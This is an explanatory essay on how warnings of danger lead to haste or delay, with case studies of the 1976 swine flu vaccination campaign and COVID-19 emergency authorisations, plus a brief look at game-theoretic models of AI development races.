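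Calling a fix temporary may not help much, because people get used to the fix. In 1993 a ski resort in Vermont applied to put up lights for night skiing on Mount Mansfield, and opponents objected that the lights would spoil the region's rural character. According to Patt and Zeckhauser's chapter, the resort persuaded the state to allow a one-year experiment. Night skiing was a commercial failure, which weakened the case for the lights, but by the end of the season they had become normal and most of the opposition had faded, so the state let them stay.

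### Information among rivals

The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that public information can leave everyone worse off even if nobody makes a mistake. For example, suppose two farmers each have a crop worth 100 and know that a storm will destroy one of the crops, but not which. They can agree to share whatever survives, which guarantees each of them 50. If an accurate forecast reveals which crop will be lost before they sign, the farmer whose crop will survive has no reason to share and keeps the full 100, while the other gets nothing. Before the forecast, both would have preferred that nobody publish it.

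This holds only if the farmers can't use the forecast to save the crop and haven't already insured each other. Where a warning lets people prevent damage, the benefit can easily outweigh the lost insurance. But a similar problem could arise with testing. Countries that don't know where an epidemic will strike all have a reason to help pay for a vaccine trial. If a forecast ruled some of them out, those countries would have less reason to contribute.

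In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modelled teams racing to build a powerful AI and found a different way for information to do harm. Each team gets a random capability between zero and some maximum, then chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams.

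Two teams with a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 0.4 both choose full safety if neither knows any capabilities, even its own, so there is no risk of disaster. If both know everything, a team that is slightly behind can see that cutting a little safety would put it in front. The leader has to cut its own safety until overtaking is unattractive, and its safety then equals its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.1, safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%. The average chance over all possible leads is about 35%.

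In this model, knowing who leads is most dangerous when the race is close, but it can reduce the risk when one team is far ahead. If enmity is at its maximum of 1, so that losing is as bad as disaster, two teams that don't know who leads run a 50% risk. If they know that one of them leads by 0.8, the risk is only 20%, because the leader can be careful and still win. On average, however, full knowledge raises the risk to about 67%.

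In the model, the teams already know exactly how much danger comes with each level of safety, so they learn only how capable they are. An evaluation of an AI system can reveal both its capability and its danger. If a published test result shows that a system is dangerous and that its developer is barely ahead, it may encourage both caution and racing.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that even a forecast of much greater danger may not slow a race. If a developer expects its rival to launch anyway, and a catastrophe would hurt both equally whoever caused it, the expected harm is the same whether the developer launches or waits, so its choice depends on the prize for being first. In Tan's model, a larger catastrophe even widens the range of conditions in which developers launch at an expected loss.

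The cancellation depends on strong assumptions, mainly that the winner takes nearly everything and that a developer can't make a catastrophe less likely by waiting. In the 2016 model a developer can, because the winner's precautions determine the risk. Tan also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which safe development is a stable outcome if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. That model describes players who haven't yet started racing, while Tan's describes a race already under way. A frightening forecast may therefore do more good early, when rivals can still agree to hold back.

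There is also evidence that uncertainty can damage cooperation. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments based on climate change, in which players must jointly invest enough to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. Cooperation collapsed when players didn't know where the threshold was, even among those who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate, so a more precise forecast would have helped them.

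### When one person can act for everyone

Information can lead to worse decisions even among people who all want the same thing. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member acts if they estimate that the action would do more good than harm. The most optimistic member therefore determines whether it happens, and that member's estimate is probably too high.

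Suppose a fix would do more harm than good, and each person who studies it has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is worth using. If one person can use it, the chance of a mistake is 10%. If ten people can, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them makes the mistake is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A warning that prompts ten people to consider the fix instead of one can therefore do damage even if it also improves their judgement. To bring the chance back to 10%, each of them would have to be wrong only about 1% of the time.

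Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that people in this position give weight to what the others think, for instance by holding a vote or asking why nobody else has acted. The curse can also stop good actions when any one person can block them. If ten officials must all approve a good fix, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, there is a 65% chance that the fix will be blocked.

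### Doing too little

People may be at least as prone to harmful inaction as to hasty action. In *Status quo bias in decision making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) found in a series of experiments that people disproportionately stick with the current arrangement. They saw the same pattern in university staff's actual choices of health plans and pensions.

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, studied a case much closer to the choice between a danger and a fix. They asked people to imagine a disease that could kill a child, and a vaccine that would prevent the disease but could itself kill. Many were reluctant to vaccinate even when the vaccine was much less likely to kill than the disease. They showed omission bias, judging a death caused by acting as worse than one caused by failing to act.

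In one version of the experiment, Ritov and Baron told some people that deaths from the vaccine occurred only in a particular risk group, but that no test could show whether a child belonged to it. The overall chance of death was the same as before, so the extra information should not have affected their decisions, but it made them more reluctant to vaccinate.

Researchers disagree about how general this reluctance is. Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, argued that the earlier studies had not convincingly shown it. They found that a clear majority of their participants favoured vaccination when the disease and the vaccine carried equal risks.

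Officials ignore warnings too. In November 1985 the Colombian volcano Nevado del Ruiz erupted and sent mudflows over the town of Armero, killing about 23,000 people. Scientists had published a map weeks earlier that showed the town in the danger zone. Voight (1990) concluded that the authorities had been unwilling to accept the consequences of an early evacuation or a false alarm. Evacuation did not need testing, since people who left the valley would clearly survive a mudflow.

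The fear of a false alarm has some basis, since more people die in tornadoes where false alarms are common. Mengesha argues similarly that in AI safety policies, false alarms damage a warning system's credibility and create pressure to relax its standards, while missed dangers allow harm to build up unseen. An exaggerated forecast could therefore lead people to act hastily the first time and neglect the next warning.

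Critics of drug regulation have long argued that delaying drugs kills more people than approving them too quickly. They also point to blame, but as a cause of delay rather than haste. The victims of a harmful drug can be identified and can hire lawyers, while patients who die waiting for a good drug rarely know that it could have saved them.

In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson and colleagues (2008) studied a 1992 law that let the US regulator charge companies fees and use the money to review drugs faster. They estimated that faster access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 were lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. That is strong evidence that the old delays were harmful. But the law shortened only the wait after trials, which companies still had to complete, so the estimate supports reviewing test results quickly and is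 not evidence for skipping the tests.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to have serious safety problems later. One plausible reason is that reviewers rushed.

### Which mistake is more common?

Nobody has counted how often warnings lead to haste and how often they lead to delay, and which is more common seems to depend on the setting. A drug regulator that applies the same false-positive limit to every disease could even make both mistakes, by being too strict about drugs for the deadliest diseases and too lenient about drugs for some milder ones.

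Attention to different dangers is just as uneven. Patt and Zeckhauser's chapter cites a 1987 report by the US Environmental Protection Agency, which showed that the agency's policies focused disproportionately on the risks people cared about. Toxic waste dumps received ample federal money, while indoor air pollution, a much greater statistical danger, went largely unnoticed.

Well-known cases are a poor guide to whether harmful haste or harmful delay is more common, because haste is easier to see. A drug that kills patients in a trial makes a better story than a useful drug that arrived three years late. Suppose there are 100 cases of each mistake, and historians write about 20 of the hasty decisions and 5 of the delays. Someone who relied on their books would think harmful haste was four times as common as harmful delay.

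Successes are also easy to miss. If a hurried fix prevents a disaster, people may conclude that there was never any danger. If officials sensibly ignore a weak warning and nothing happens, there is nothing to write about. To get a fair count, researchers would have to choose a set of warnings without knowing how they turned out, then track what happened after each one.

Patt and Zeckhauser argue in their chapter that we can't tell from history whether society has been reckless or sensibly cautious about global catastrophes. Too few have occurred to establish whether an event that experts give a 1 in 1,000 chance really has a chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

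## What happened in the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign?

In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole country against a strain of influenza that never spread. The next administration's health secretary asked Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and the physician Harvey Fineberg to find out how the government had made its decisions. Their report, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), reconstructs those decisions from official files and interviews with the people involved.

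### The outbreak at Fort Dix

In January 1976 new recruits crowded into Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and many came down with respiratory infections. The Victoria strain, which was already circulating, caused most of the flu cases. But by 13 February laboratories had found a swine flu virus in samples from five soldiers, one of whom had died.

Health officials had several reasons to worry. The soldiers seemed to have caught the virus from each other, not from pigs. People under 50 had no antibodies to it. Its surface proteins differed from those of the flu then circulating, and leading experts assumed that such a change always brought a pandemic, a worldwide epidemic. The virus also resembled the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans.

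The outbreak was small and short. In *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (2006), Gaydos, Top and colleagues count 13 cases, including the death. They estimate from blood tests that about 230 recruits caught the virus, or 142 on a stricter count. Neustadt and Fineberg had put the figure as high as 500. The last known patient entered hospital on 9 February. By 19 March investigators had documented 301 cases of Victoria flu in the surrounding region but never isolated the swine virus outside the base.

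The discovery looked more ominous because of a belief that flu pandemics came in a regular cycle. That same week the virologist Edwin Kilbourne had warned in the *New York Times* that they came every 11 years and that the next was close. Walter Dowdle, who ran the Center for Disease Control (CDC) laboratory that identified the virus, explains in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (2006) that this cycle depended on counting a 1947 epidemic as a pandemic, and that scientists later reclassified it. The recognised pandemics began in 1890, 1918, 1957 and 1968, with gaps of 28, 39 and 11 years.

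The 1976 forecast was better than earlier ones in one way, because scientists identified the new strain at the end of one flu season, months before the next. In 1957 and 1968, they had identified the new strains too late to make enough vaccine. The extra time made mass vaccination possible, but nobody could tell whether the virus would spread.

### One decision instead of two

The CDC's outside advisers on immunisation met on 10 March. Neustadt and Fineberg found that most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, while Kilbourne thought it very likely. The advisers didn't compare these estimates at the meeting. They agreed that manufacturers should make the vaccine and that officials should plan how to give it.

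The manufacturers needed a quick answer because they grew vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, had just finished the next season's supply, and would normally have slaughtered the roosters at that point. But this deadline applied only to making the vaccine, since the first injections were months away.

Russell Alexander, a professor of public health, asked what would make them store the vaccine instead of giving it to everyone. According to a reporter who was there, nobody answered. Alexander later said he was "conservative about putting foreign material into the human body", especially into 200 million bodies.

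Three days later David Sencer, the CDC's director, finished a memorandum for the health secretary, David Mathews, with four options:

1. Do nothing beyond the usual flu advice.
2. Buy vaccine for the 58 million people whose care the federal government already paid for, and encourage everyone else to get it through the usual channels.
3. Vaccinate everyone through government clinics.
4. Vaccinate everyone through both government clinics and private doctors, at a cost of about $134 million.

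Sencer recommended the fourth option, which meant vaccinating 213 million people in three months. He described the choice as "go or no go". None of the options was to make enough vaccine for everyone and store it until the virus reappeared.

The forecast became more alarming as it moved up the government, although no new evidence had arrived:

| Date | Source | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Most advisers, privately | 2% to 20% chance of a pandemic |
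| 13 March | Sencer's memo | "Strong possibility" of widespread swine flu |
| 15 March | Mathews, to the budget director | The virus "will kill one million Americans" |
| 24 March | President Gerald Ford, in public | "Very real possibility" of an epidemic, severity unknown |

Mathews had treated a pandemic as certain and assumed it would be as deadly as 1918, but these are separate questions. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that a 2% chance of spread combined with a 2% chance of such severity is only a 1 in 2,500 chance. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), Sencer and Donald Millar, the programme's manager at the CDC, maintain that the CDC had deliberately played down 1918. But Sencer's memo lists the link to 1918 as its second fact, along with the number of deaths.

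Ford's aides told him that the programme could only hurt him politically. He would look like an alarmist if no pandemic came, and would seem to have done too little if one did. One aide also thought that Sencer's memo was bound to leak if Ford rejected it, and called it "a gun to our head". On 24 March Ford met a group of scientists that didn't include Alexander. He asked for objections, but nobody spoke, and nobody took up his offer to hear doubts in private. He announced the programme that afternoon. One of the scientists later regretted not telling him to hold off vaccinating until the threat was real.

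### A summer without swine flu

Researchers began field trials on 21 April with thousands of volunteers. A single dose worked well enough in adults but not in children. Vaccine made from whole virus particles protected children but often caused sore arms or fever, while vaccine made from split particles was gentler but didn't protect them.

Two doses might have solved the problem, but the first trials hadn't tested that. In March, several outside scientists had suggested testing a second dose, but the planners were counting on one dose per person and didn't follow the suggestion. One of the officials responsible later admitted that it would have been easy to bring the children in those trials back for a second injection in the spring. A second round of trials lasted until November and showed that two doses of split vaccine worked. By then there was only enough split vaccine for about one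 child in twelve.

In late June, insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers. They were worried less about its safety than about the cost of handling a large number of claims, many of them baseless, from up to 200 million people. The manufacturers kept making vaccine in bulk but wouldn't bottle it. Sencer and Millar think the manufacturers' demand for government protection gave the public the impression that something was wrong with the vaccine.

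Congress was reluctant to help until early August, when newspapers reported a deadly respiratory disease among people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. For a few days swine flu was a suspected cause. The CDC ruled it out, but support for the bill had already grown, and Ford signed it on 12 August. Under the law, people who believed the vaccine had injured them would claim against the federal government, which could recover the money from a negligent company. The law took effect on 1 October, so vaccination could not start before then.

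During these delays, the southern hemisphere's winter passed without swine flu, but nobody used this evidence to update the risk estimate. Dowdle reports that 15 experts surveyed from April into May put the chance of further outbreaks at 10%. If the chance of a pandemic was also 10%, and a pandemic virus had an 80% chance of appearing somewhere by September, its absence should have lowered the estimate to about 2%.

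Ford had no numerical estimate of the probability of a pandemic that he could revise downward. In July he asked Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, whether anything had changed. Cooper replied that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. This was true, but it would have remained true however many months passed without a case. Neustadt and Fineberg report that most specialists felt the odds were dropping week by week.

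### The campaign and its suspension

Vaccination began on 1 October. On 11 October three people over 70, all with heart conditions, died soon after getting their injections at the same clinic in Pittsburgh. Nine states suspended their programmes. Millar explained that among people aged 70 to 74, about 10 to 12 in every 100,000 die on any given day, so some would inevitably die soon after a flu shot. Officials had not told the public this beforehand because they worried it would discourage people from getting vaccinated. Ford and his family had their injections on television, and most of the states resumed vaccinating.

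In late November a doctor in Minnesota reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder in which paralysis usually spreads up the body. The state's immunisation officer called the CDC, but the doctor who took the call showed no interest in an isolated case. More reports followed from Minnesota, Alabama and New Jersey. CDC staff then surveyed neurologists in 11 states and found signs of a higher risk of the syndrome among vaccinated people. On 16 December the government suspended the programme, and mass vaccination never resumed.

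More than 40 million civilians received the vaccine. *Lessons Learned from 1976 Swine Influenza Program*, a draft review from the US health department, lists 532 reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, with 32 deaths.

The vaccine didn't cause all of these cases. *Is an Increased Risk of Developing Guillain–Barré Syndrome Associated with Seasonal Influenza Vaccination?*, a review of later studies, gives a normal rate of about two cases per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, 45 million people would have about 17 cases a week without the vaccine. *Vaccine Hesitancy* and *Lighting Strikes Twice* both give the usual later estimate of one additional case for every 100,000 people vaccinated. That comes to about 450 additional cases among 45 million people, so the vaccine probably caused most of the reported cases, though nobody can say which ones.

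The suspension also did some harm. Manufacturers had combined the Victoria flu vaccine, meant for elderly and chronically ill people, with the swine flu vaccine. When Victoria flu broke out in a Miami nursing home in January 1977, the only vaccine against it was in the suspended stock. The new health secretary released the combined vaccine in February for people at high risk.

### The case for storing the vaccine

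Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticize the government for deciding to make the vaccine and deciding to give it at the same time. In *Reflections*, the last chapter of their report, they argue that officials should have separated the two decisions and agreed in advance what evidence would change the plan. One possibility was an automatic trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Without such a trigger, nobody could say how many quiet months would justify stopping. Fineberg told the Bulletin of the World Health Organization that combining everything into one decision was the "fundamental strategic flaw".

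Alexander had proposed something similar in April. He wrote to Sencer recommending vaccination only if there was another outbreak, and thought there was time to be cautious if none had appeared by September. Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine and had stood beside Ford at the announcement, adopted a similar view in June. He wanted trained volunteers in every area, ready to vaccinate everyone there within a day or two. Other countries were already more cautious. Britain, for example, planned to vaccinate high-risk groups and keep a small stockpile.

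The CDC raised the serious objection that the virus might spread faster than people could be vaccinated from a stockpile. Its staff estimated that vaccinating 160 million people from a stockpile would take nine to 11 weeks, including two to four weeks to hire and train workers. The new strains of 1957 and 1968 had reached a third of the states 10 and 12 weeks, respectively, after scientists first isolated them. Since immunity takes about two weeks to develop, the campaign had to finish vaccinating people in eight to 10 weeks to protect them before the virus had spread that far.

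By these figures, the stockpile plan might have missed its target by only a week or so. Neustadt and Fineberg question several of the assumptions behind the figures, including a six-day working week during a national emergency. The CDC staff also conceded that the 1957 and 1968 pandemics might be poor guides to how fast this virus would spread, since it had not got beyond one base. They seem to have been too optimistic about the pace of vaccination, because the actual campaign reached just over 40 million civilians in 11 weeks, about a quarter of the number they expected to reach in seven. Fear of a real pandemic would surely have brought more people in, but it's hard to know how many.

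Sencer and Millar defend the decision to vaccinate without waiting, though they accept that it deserves serious debate. They note that in 1918 an army camp had an outbreak in April but widespread disease came only in late summer, so a few months without spread were little reassurance. If a pandemic virus had only a 50% chance of being seen by September, its absence would have lowered a 10% estimate of pandemic risk to about 5% instead of 2%. Alexander had used the same history to argue for waiting, because if a severe wave usually comes months after the first cases, there is time to respond after those cases appear.

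Their broader argument is that when lives are at stake, overreacting is better than underreacting. They compare the programme's direct cost of $137 million with the much greater cost of a pandemic. Kilbourne also defended immediate vaccination years later, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. The argument is a good one for buying the vaccine, which kept every option open, but a weaker one for injecting millions of healthy people, which nobody could undo. The CDC estimated that storing the vaccine for a year would have added only $7 million to $8 million to the cost.

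### Was the forecast, the vaccine or the process at fault?

The campaign clearly passes the first two checks for whether a warning caused haste. The discovery at Fort Dix came before the decision, and Sencer, Mathews and Ford all cited it. The result is more mixed on the third check, whether they skipped a feasible test because of the warning. They kept the field trials, but they started vaccinating people without first waiting to see whether the virus would return.

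Officials refused to separate making the vaccine from using it partly because they feared a fast-moving virus and partly because they feared blame. At least one senior official warned Sencer about how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. Among the advisers, Kilbourne and Cooper also wanted to raise the profile of preventive medicine, and the programme looked like a good opportunity. Neustadt and Fineberg rule out party politics as a motive. The pandemic warning was the main reason the programme existed, but it doesn't fully explain why officials refused to treat production and use as separate decisions.

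It would be unfair to call the vaccine untested in the way that the heart drugs were. Kilbourne mentions a trial in 3,000 people. If the vaccine causes one extra case of the syndrome per 100,000 people, a trial of that size has about a 3% chance of including even one person whom the vaccine paralyses. A 95% chance would require about 300,000 people, and distinguishing the effect from ordinary cases of the syndrome would require many more. No practical trial could have detected the risk before the flu season, so in that respect giving the vaccine in October was not hasty.

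Michael Hattwick, who ran the CDC's monitoring system, had expected some neurological complications from the vaccine and thought Guillain-Barré syndrome was a likely one. But nobody had worked out what the government would do if a rare but serious side effect appeared and the flu did not, even though the advisers themselves thought the flu probably wouldn't appear.

According to Sencer's memo, the fairly mild pandemic of 1968 killed 14 in every 100,000 Americans. A vaccine that was 70% effective, in the middle of the range Neustadt and Fineberg give, would have prevented about 10 of those deaths. The 32 deaths from Guillain-Barré syndrome amount to about 0.07 per 100,000 people vaccinated. By this rough calculation, counting only deaths, vaccination was better than doing nothing if the chance of such a pandemic was above about 0.7%. If each case of paralysis is considered as bad as a death,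 the threshold rises to about 10%.

But officials could have stored the vaccine instead. Suppose that waiting for a second outbreak would have halved the protection. With a 10% chance of a pandemic, immediate vaccination would save about 0.5 more lives per 100,000 people than waiting. With a 2% chance, it would save only 0.1 more, barely above the 0.07 deaths from the side effect, and would cause one more case of the syndrome per 100,000 people. A real chance of a pandemic as severe as the one in 1918 would strengthen the case for immediate use, and nobody in 1976 knew how much harm the side effect would cause. Even so, a decision that made sense in March might no longer have made sense by October.

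The decision process therefore deserves most of the blame. The forecast was poor in some ways, particularly because it relied on an 11-year cycle and became more alarming as it was passed up to the White House, but most of the advisers' private estimates were reasonable. If the advisers had given Ford those estimates in March and lowered them over the summer, he would have had a reason to keep the vaccine in storage. The vaccine's rare side effect ended the programme only because there was no swine flu for the vaccine to prevent. Fineberg thinks the paralysis cases would hardly have been noticed in a real pandemic.

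## What happened when treatments were authorised early in later epidemics?

By March 2020 the COVID-19 epidemic had arrived, and doctors had no treatment shown to work against the disease. In 1976, by contrast, the US government had a vaccine that researchers had tried in thousands of volunteers, for an epidemic that never came.

### The legal standard

To approve a new drug, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needs "substantial evidence" that it works, which normally means well-controlled trials. In an emergency the agency can instead issue an *emergency use authorization*. This is temporary permission to use an unapproved product, or to use an approved one for a new purpose. The health secretary must first declare that circumstances justify it. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) then sets four conditions:

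1. The disease is serious or life-threatening.
2. It is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective".
3. The known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks.
4. There is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

The law requires the FDA to consider data from controlled trials "if available", according to FDA's *Authorization of Emergency Use for Two Animal Drugs* (2025), so a drug that has never been tested in one can qualify. The "may be effective" standard doesn't correspond to any particular probability, so a drug with a 20% chance of working and a drug with a 90% chance could both pass. The FDA can ask for more than this minimum, and its guidance encourages manufacturers to run trials alongside an emergency authorisation or instead of one.

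Temporary authorisations can last for years. According to FDA guidance, those for COVID-19 tests, masks and other devices end on 26 December 2026, more than six years after the first was issued.

### Hydroxychloroquine

Hydroxychloroquine is an old drug for malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. Early in 2020, laboratories found that it acted against the new coronavirus in cells. On 20 March, Gautret, Lagier and colleagues (2020), in *Hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin as a treatment of COVID-19*, reported that it also cleared the virus from patients in France. They compared how many of 20 treated and 16 untreated patients still had detectable virus after six days. The untreated patients were at another hospital or had refused the treatment. The study had started with 26 treated patients, but the analysis left out six, including three who went into intensive care and one who died.

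The epidemiologist Frits Rosendaal later reviewed the study and listed ten serious problems. Retraction Watch's *French hydroxychloroquine study has major methodological shortcomings and is fully irresponsible* (2020) quotes his verdict that the results "do not justify any conclusion at all". The journal retracted the paper in 2024. Among other things, it couldn't confirm that every patient had joined after the study got ethical approval, and one author believed the two hospitals had run or interpreted their virus tests differently. Five of the authors disputed the retraction.

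The FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine and a related drug, chloroquine, on 28 March, eight days after the French paper appeared. In a later memorandum, the FDA (2020) said it had relied on the laboratory work, the French study, a brief report on 100 patients in China that didn't specify its comparison group, and existing recommendations from countries such as China and South Korea. The agency had reasoned that if a drug reduced the amount of virus, patients would probably do better, which was the same kind of inference cardiologists had made about extra heartbeats.

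A better test of hydroxychloroquine was already under way when the drug was authorised, but the results came out afterwards. *Hydroxychloroquine in patients with mainly mild to moderate coronavirus disease 2019* (Tang and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial that randomly assigned 150 patients at 16 Chinese hospitals in February to receive either the drug with standard care or standard care alone. Half of the patients given the drug were clear of the virus within eight days, and half of those given only standard care were clear within seven.

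The decisive evidence came from RECOVERY, a trial that Oxford University ran in 176 British hospitals. It was a *platform trial*, in which several treatments share one comparison group and researchers can add or drop treatments as results arrive. A computer randomly assigned each patient to usual care alone or usual care plus one of the drugs. The main outcome was whether the patient died within 28 days. Doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting, which can bias judgements about symptoms but matters much less when the outcome is death.

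On 5 June, 11 weeks after the first patient joined, the investigators closed the hydroxychloroquine part of the RECOVERY trial. *Current COVID-19 treatments*, a literature review, reports that in the final count 421 of 1,561 patients on the drug died (27.0%), compared with 790 of 3,155 on usual care (25.0%). Allowing for chance, the result was compatible with between 3% fewer deaths and 23% more. The trial therefore ruled out a large benefit but didn't prove that the drug killed people. Most of the 11 final-stage trials in a later review, *Efficacy of Ivermectin, Chloroquine/Hydroxychloroquine, and Azithromycin in Managing COVID-19*, found no significant benefit either.

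The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June. Its reviewers had also found that people had misread the laboratory studies. Those studies measured the drug's concentration in the fluid around the cells, but the hopeful predictions compared this with the much higher concentration that builds up inside lung tissue. When the reviewers compared like with like, they found that the recommended doses would leave far too little of the drug in the lungs to stop the virus, and that a large enough dose would be toxic. This calculation did not require trials in patients, and much of the information for it was available in March.

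Doctors also learned almost nothing from the authorisation. By late May the government had sent out about 2.4 million courses of hydroxychloroquine. Doctors were supposed to report what happened to each patient, but the FDA memorandum lists reports on only 1,762 people who took the drug, which is still more than received it in RECOVERY. About 32% of the 1,762 died, and without a comparison group nobody could tell whether the drug had helped or harmed them.

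By 6 May the FDA had found 109 cases of serious heart problems among COVID-19 patients who had taken one of the two drugs, 25 of them fatal. Most of these patients were also taking another drug that can disturb the heart's rhythm. Only five of all the reports the FDA had gathered mentioned use under the authorisation. The FDA couldn't calculate a rate of heart problems because nobody knew how many people had taken the drugs.

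Critics also argue that the enthusiasm drew patients away from trials of other treatments. A patient who receives a drug outside a trial doesn't contribute to a trial's comparison of treatments, and may no longer be eligible for a trial of another treatment. Researchers started almost 700 COVID-19 trials in the first quarter of 2020, and one in five tested hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine, according to *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19*. In a group of 1,376 hospital patients in New York City that spring, 59% (about 810 people) received hydroxychloroquine, roughly half the number who received it in RECOVERY. These figures make the argument plausible, but they don't show which trials the patients would otherwise have joined.

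The reaction against the drug also hindered research. *The PRINCIPLE randomised controlled open label platform trial of hydroxychloroquine* describes a British trial in people who were ill at home. Regulators closed the hydroxychloroquine arm early for reasons outside the trial. There was no sign that the drug reduced hospital admissions or deaths, but too few patients took part to be sure.

As written, the American authorisation was close to justified emergency use, because it covered only hospital patients who could not join a trial, and doctors had decades of experience with the drug's side effects. Distributing millions of courses without organising a comparison is much harder to defend, since the RECOVERY trial took only 11 weeks.

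### Convalescent plasma

*Convalescent plasma* is the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from an infection, and it contains their antibodies. From April 2020 American patients could get it through an expanded access programme, which provides unapproved treatments outside a trial. By 23 August, when the FDA authorised it for emergency use, more than 70,000 patients had received it.

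The programme had no untreated group, so its researchers could only compare patients who got plasma with many antibodies to patients who got plasma with few. At the announcement, the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, said that plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 people with COVID-19. He had mistaken a 35% relative difference in deaths for the absolute difference, which was only a few deaths per 100 patients. He corrected himself the next day.

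RECOVERY then randomly assigned 11,558 hospital patients to plasma or usual care, and 24% died in both groups. The American programme had treated six times as many patients without establishing this. Plasma did help some patients, however. A later trial gave 1,181 outpatients either antibody-rich or ordinary plasma soon after they fell ill. Of those given antibody-rich plasma, 2.9% went into hospital, compared with 6.3% of those given ordinary plasma. Most people given plasma earlier in the epidemic had probably been too sick to benefit.

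### Trials that kept up with the epidemic

Other researchers got reliable answers under the same kind of pressure:

| Trial | People or groups | Time from first enrolment to first main result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dexamethasone in RECOVERY, 2020 | 6,425 patients | 13 weeks | 22.9% died with the drug, 25.7% without |
| Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine, 2020 | About 43,500 people | 15 weeks | 8 cases with the vaccine, 162 with placebo |
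| Moderna COVID-19 vaccine, 2020 | About 30,400 people | 16 weeks | 11 cases with the vaccine, 185 with placebo |
| Ebola ring vaccination, Guinea, 2015 | 98 rings of contacts | 4 months | No cases in rings vaccinated at once, 16 in the others |
| PALM trial of Ebola drugs, Congo, 2018–19 | 681 patients | Under 9 months | 34% to 35% died on the two best drugs, 50% and 53% on the others |

The results column gives the final counts, which in some cases came later than the first announcement.

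Dexamethasone is a cheap steroid, and in January 2020 the World Health Organization had advised against giving steroids routinely for COVID-19. A doctor following expert opinion that spring might well have chosen hydroxychloroquine over dexamethasone, which turned out to work. The RECOVERY trial also showed which patients should get it. Among patients on ventilators, dexamethasone cut deaths from 41.4% to 29.3%, which means it saved about one life for every eight people treated. Among patients who didn't need oxygen, 17.8% died with the drug and 14.0% without it. That difference could be due to chance, but it gave no reason to treat them.

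If all 4,321 patients in the trial's usual-care group had received dexamethasone, about 120 fewer would probably have died. But no one knew in March that the drug would save lives, and a doctor who thought any plausible drug was worth trying would have had no way to pick it from the dozens available.

For the COVID-19 vaccines, the US government paid manufacturers to produce doses before the trials had finished, knowing that it might have to throw them away. Officials could therefore make a vaccine without committing to use it. Neustadt and Fineberg had criticised the government for not separating these decisions in 1976. The FDA also set a much stricter standard than "may be effective". It told manufacturers in June 2020 that a vaccine should prevent at least half of cases, and in October that it wanted a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose. Well over 100,000 Americans died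 of COVID-19 between the start of the two big trials in July and the first authorisation on 11 December. Earlier use could have prevented few of these deaths, because manufacturers had made enough vaccine for only a small part of the population.

Ebola researchers faced a harder ethical problem, since the disease killed about half of those it infected. In Guinea, they grouped each new patient's contacts, and the contacts of those contacts, into a "ring". They randomly assigned each ring to be vaccinated either immediately or after 21 days. To allow time for immunity to develop, they counted only cases that occurred at least ten days after the assignment. Everyone eligible could get the vaccine, and the rings vaccinated later served as the comparison group. After the first results, the researchers vaccinated every new ring immediately.

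The worst delay had come earlier. Scientists had shown by 2005 that this vaccine protected monkeys, but nobody had tested it in people when the West African epidemic began. More than 11,000 people died, and the vaccine trial started only as the epidemic was declining.

The PALM trial ran during an armed conflict and had no placebo group. It compared three newer drugs with ZMapp, an antibody treatment that had looked promising in an earlier trial of 72 people. Two of the newer drugs did much better than ZMapp, and the third, remdesivir, did no better. Doctors had already been giving all four drugs to patients outside a trial, and without random assignment they might have kept using ZMapp and remdesivir for years.

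### A harm too rare for a trial

Large trials still miss rare injuries. During the 2009 flu pandemic, more than 30 million people in Europe received the vaccine Pandemrix. It contained an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response and lets a limited supply cover more people. In 2010, doctors in Finland and Sweden noticed an unusual number of children and teenagers with narcolepsy, a lifelong disorder that makes people fall asleep suddenly. Finnish researchers estimated that it affected about one in 16,000 of those vaccinated between the ages of 4 and 19. An English study put the risk at about one in 55,000.

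At the Finnish rate, a trial that vaccinated 3,000 children would have had a 17% chance of including at least one case. Even a trial the size of Pfizer's, with some 21,700 people in the vaccine group, would have had about a 74% chance, and one case would have looked like a coincidence. Many of the children were also diagnosed months after the injection. As with the paralysis cases of 1976, only monitoring after widespread use could realistically have found the problem.

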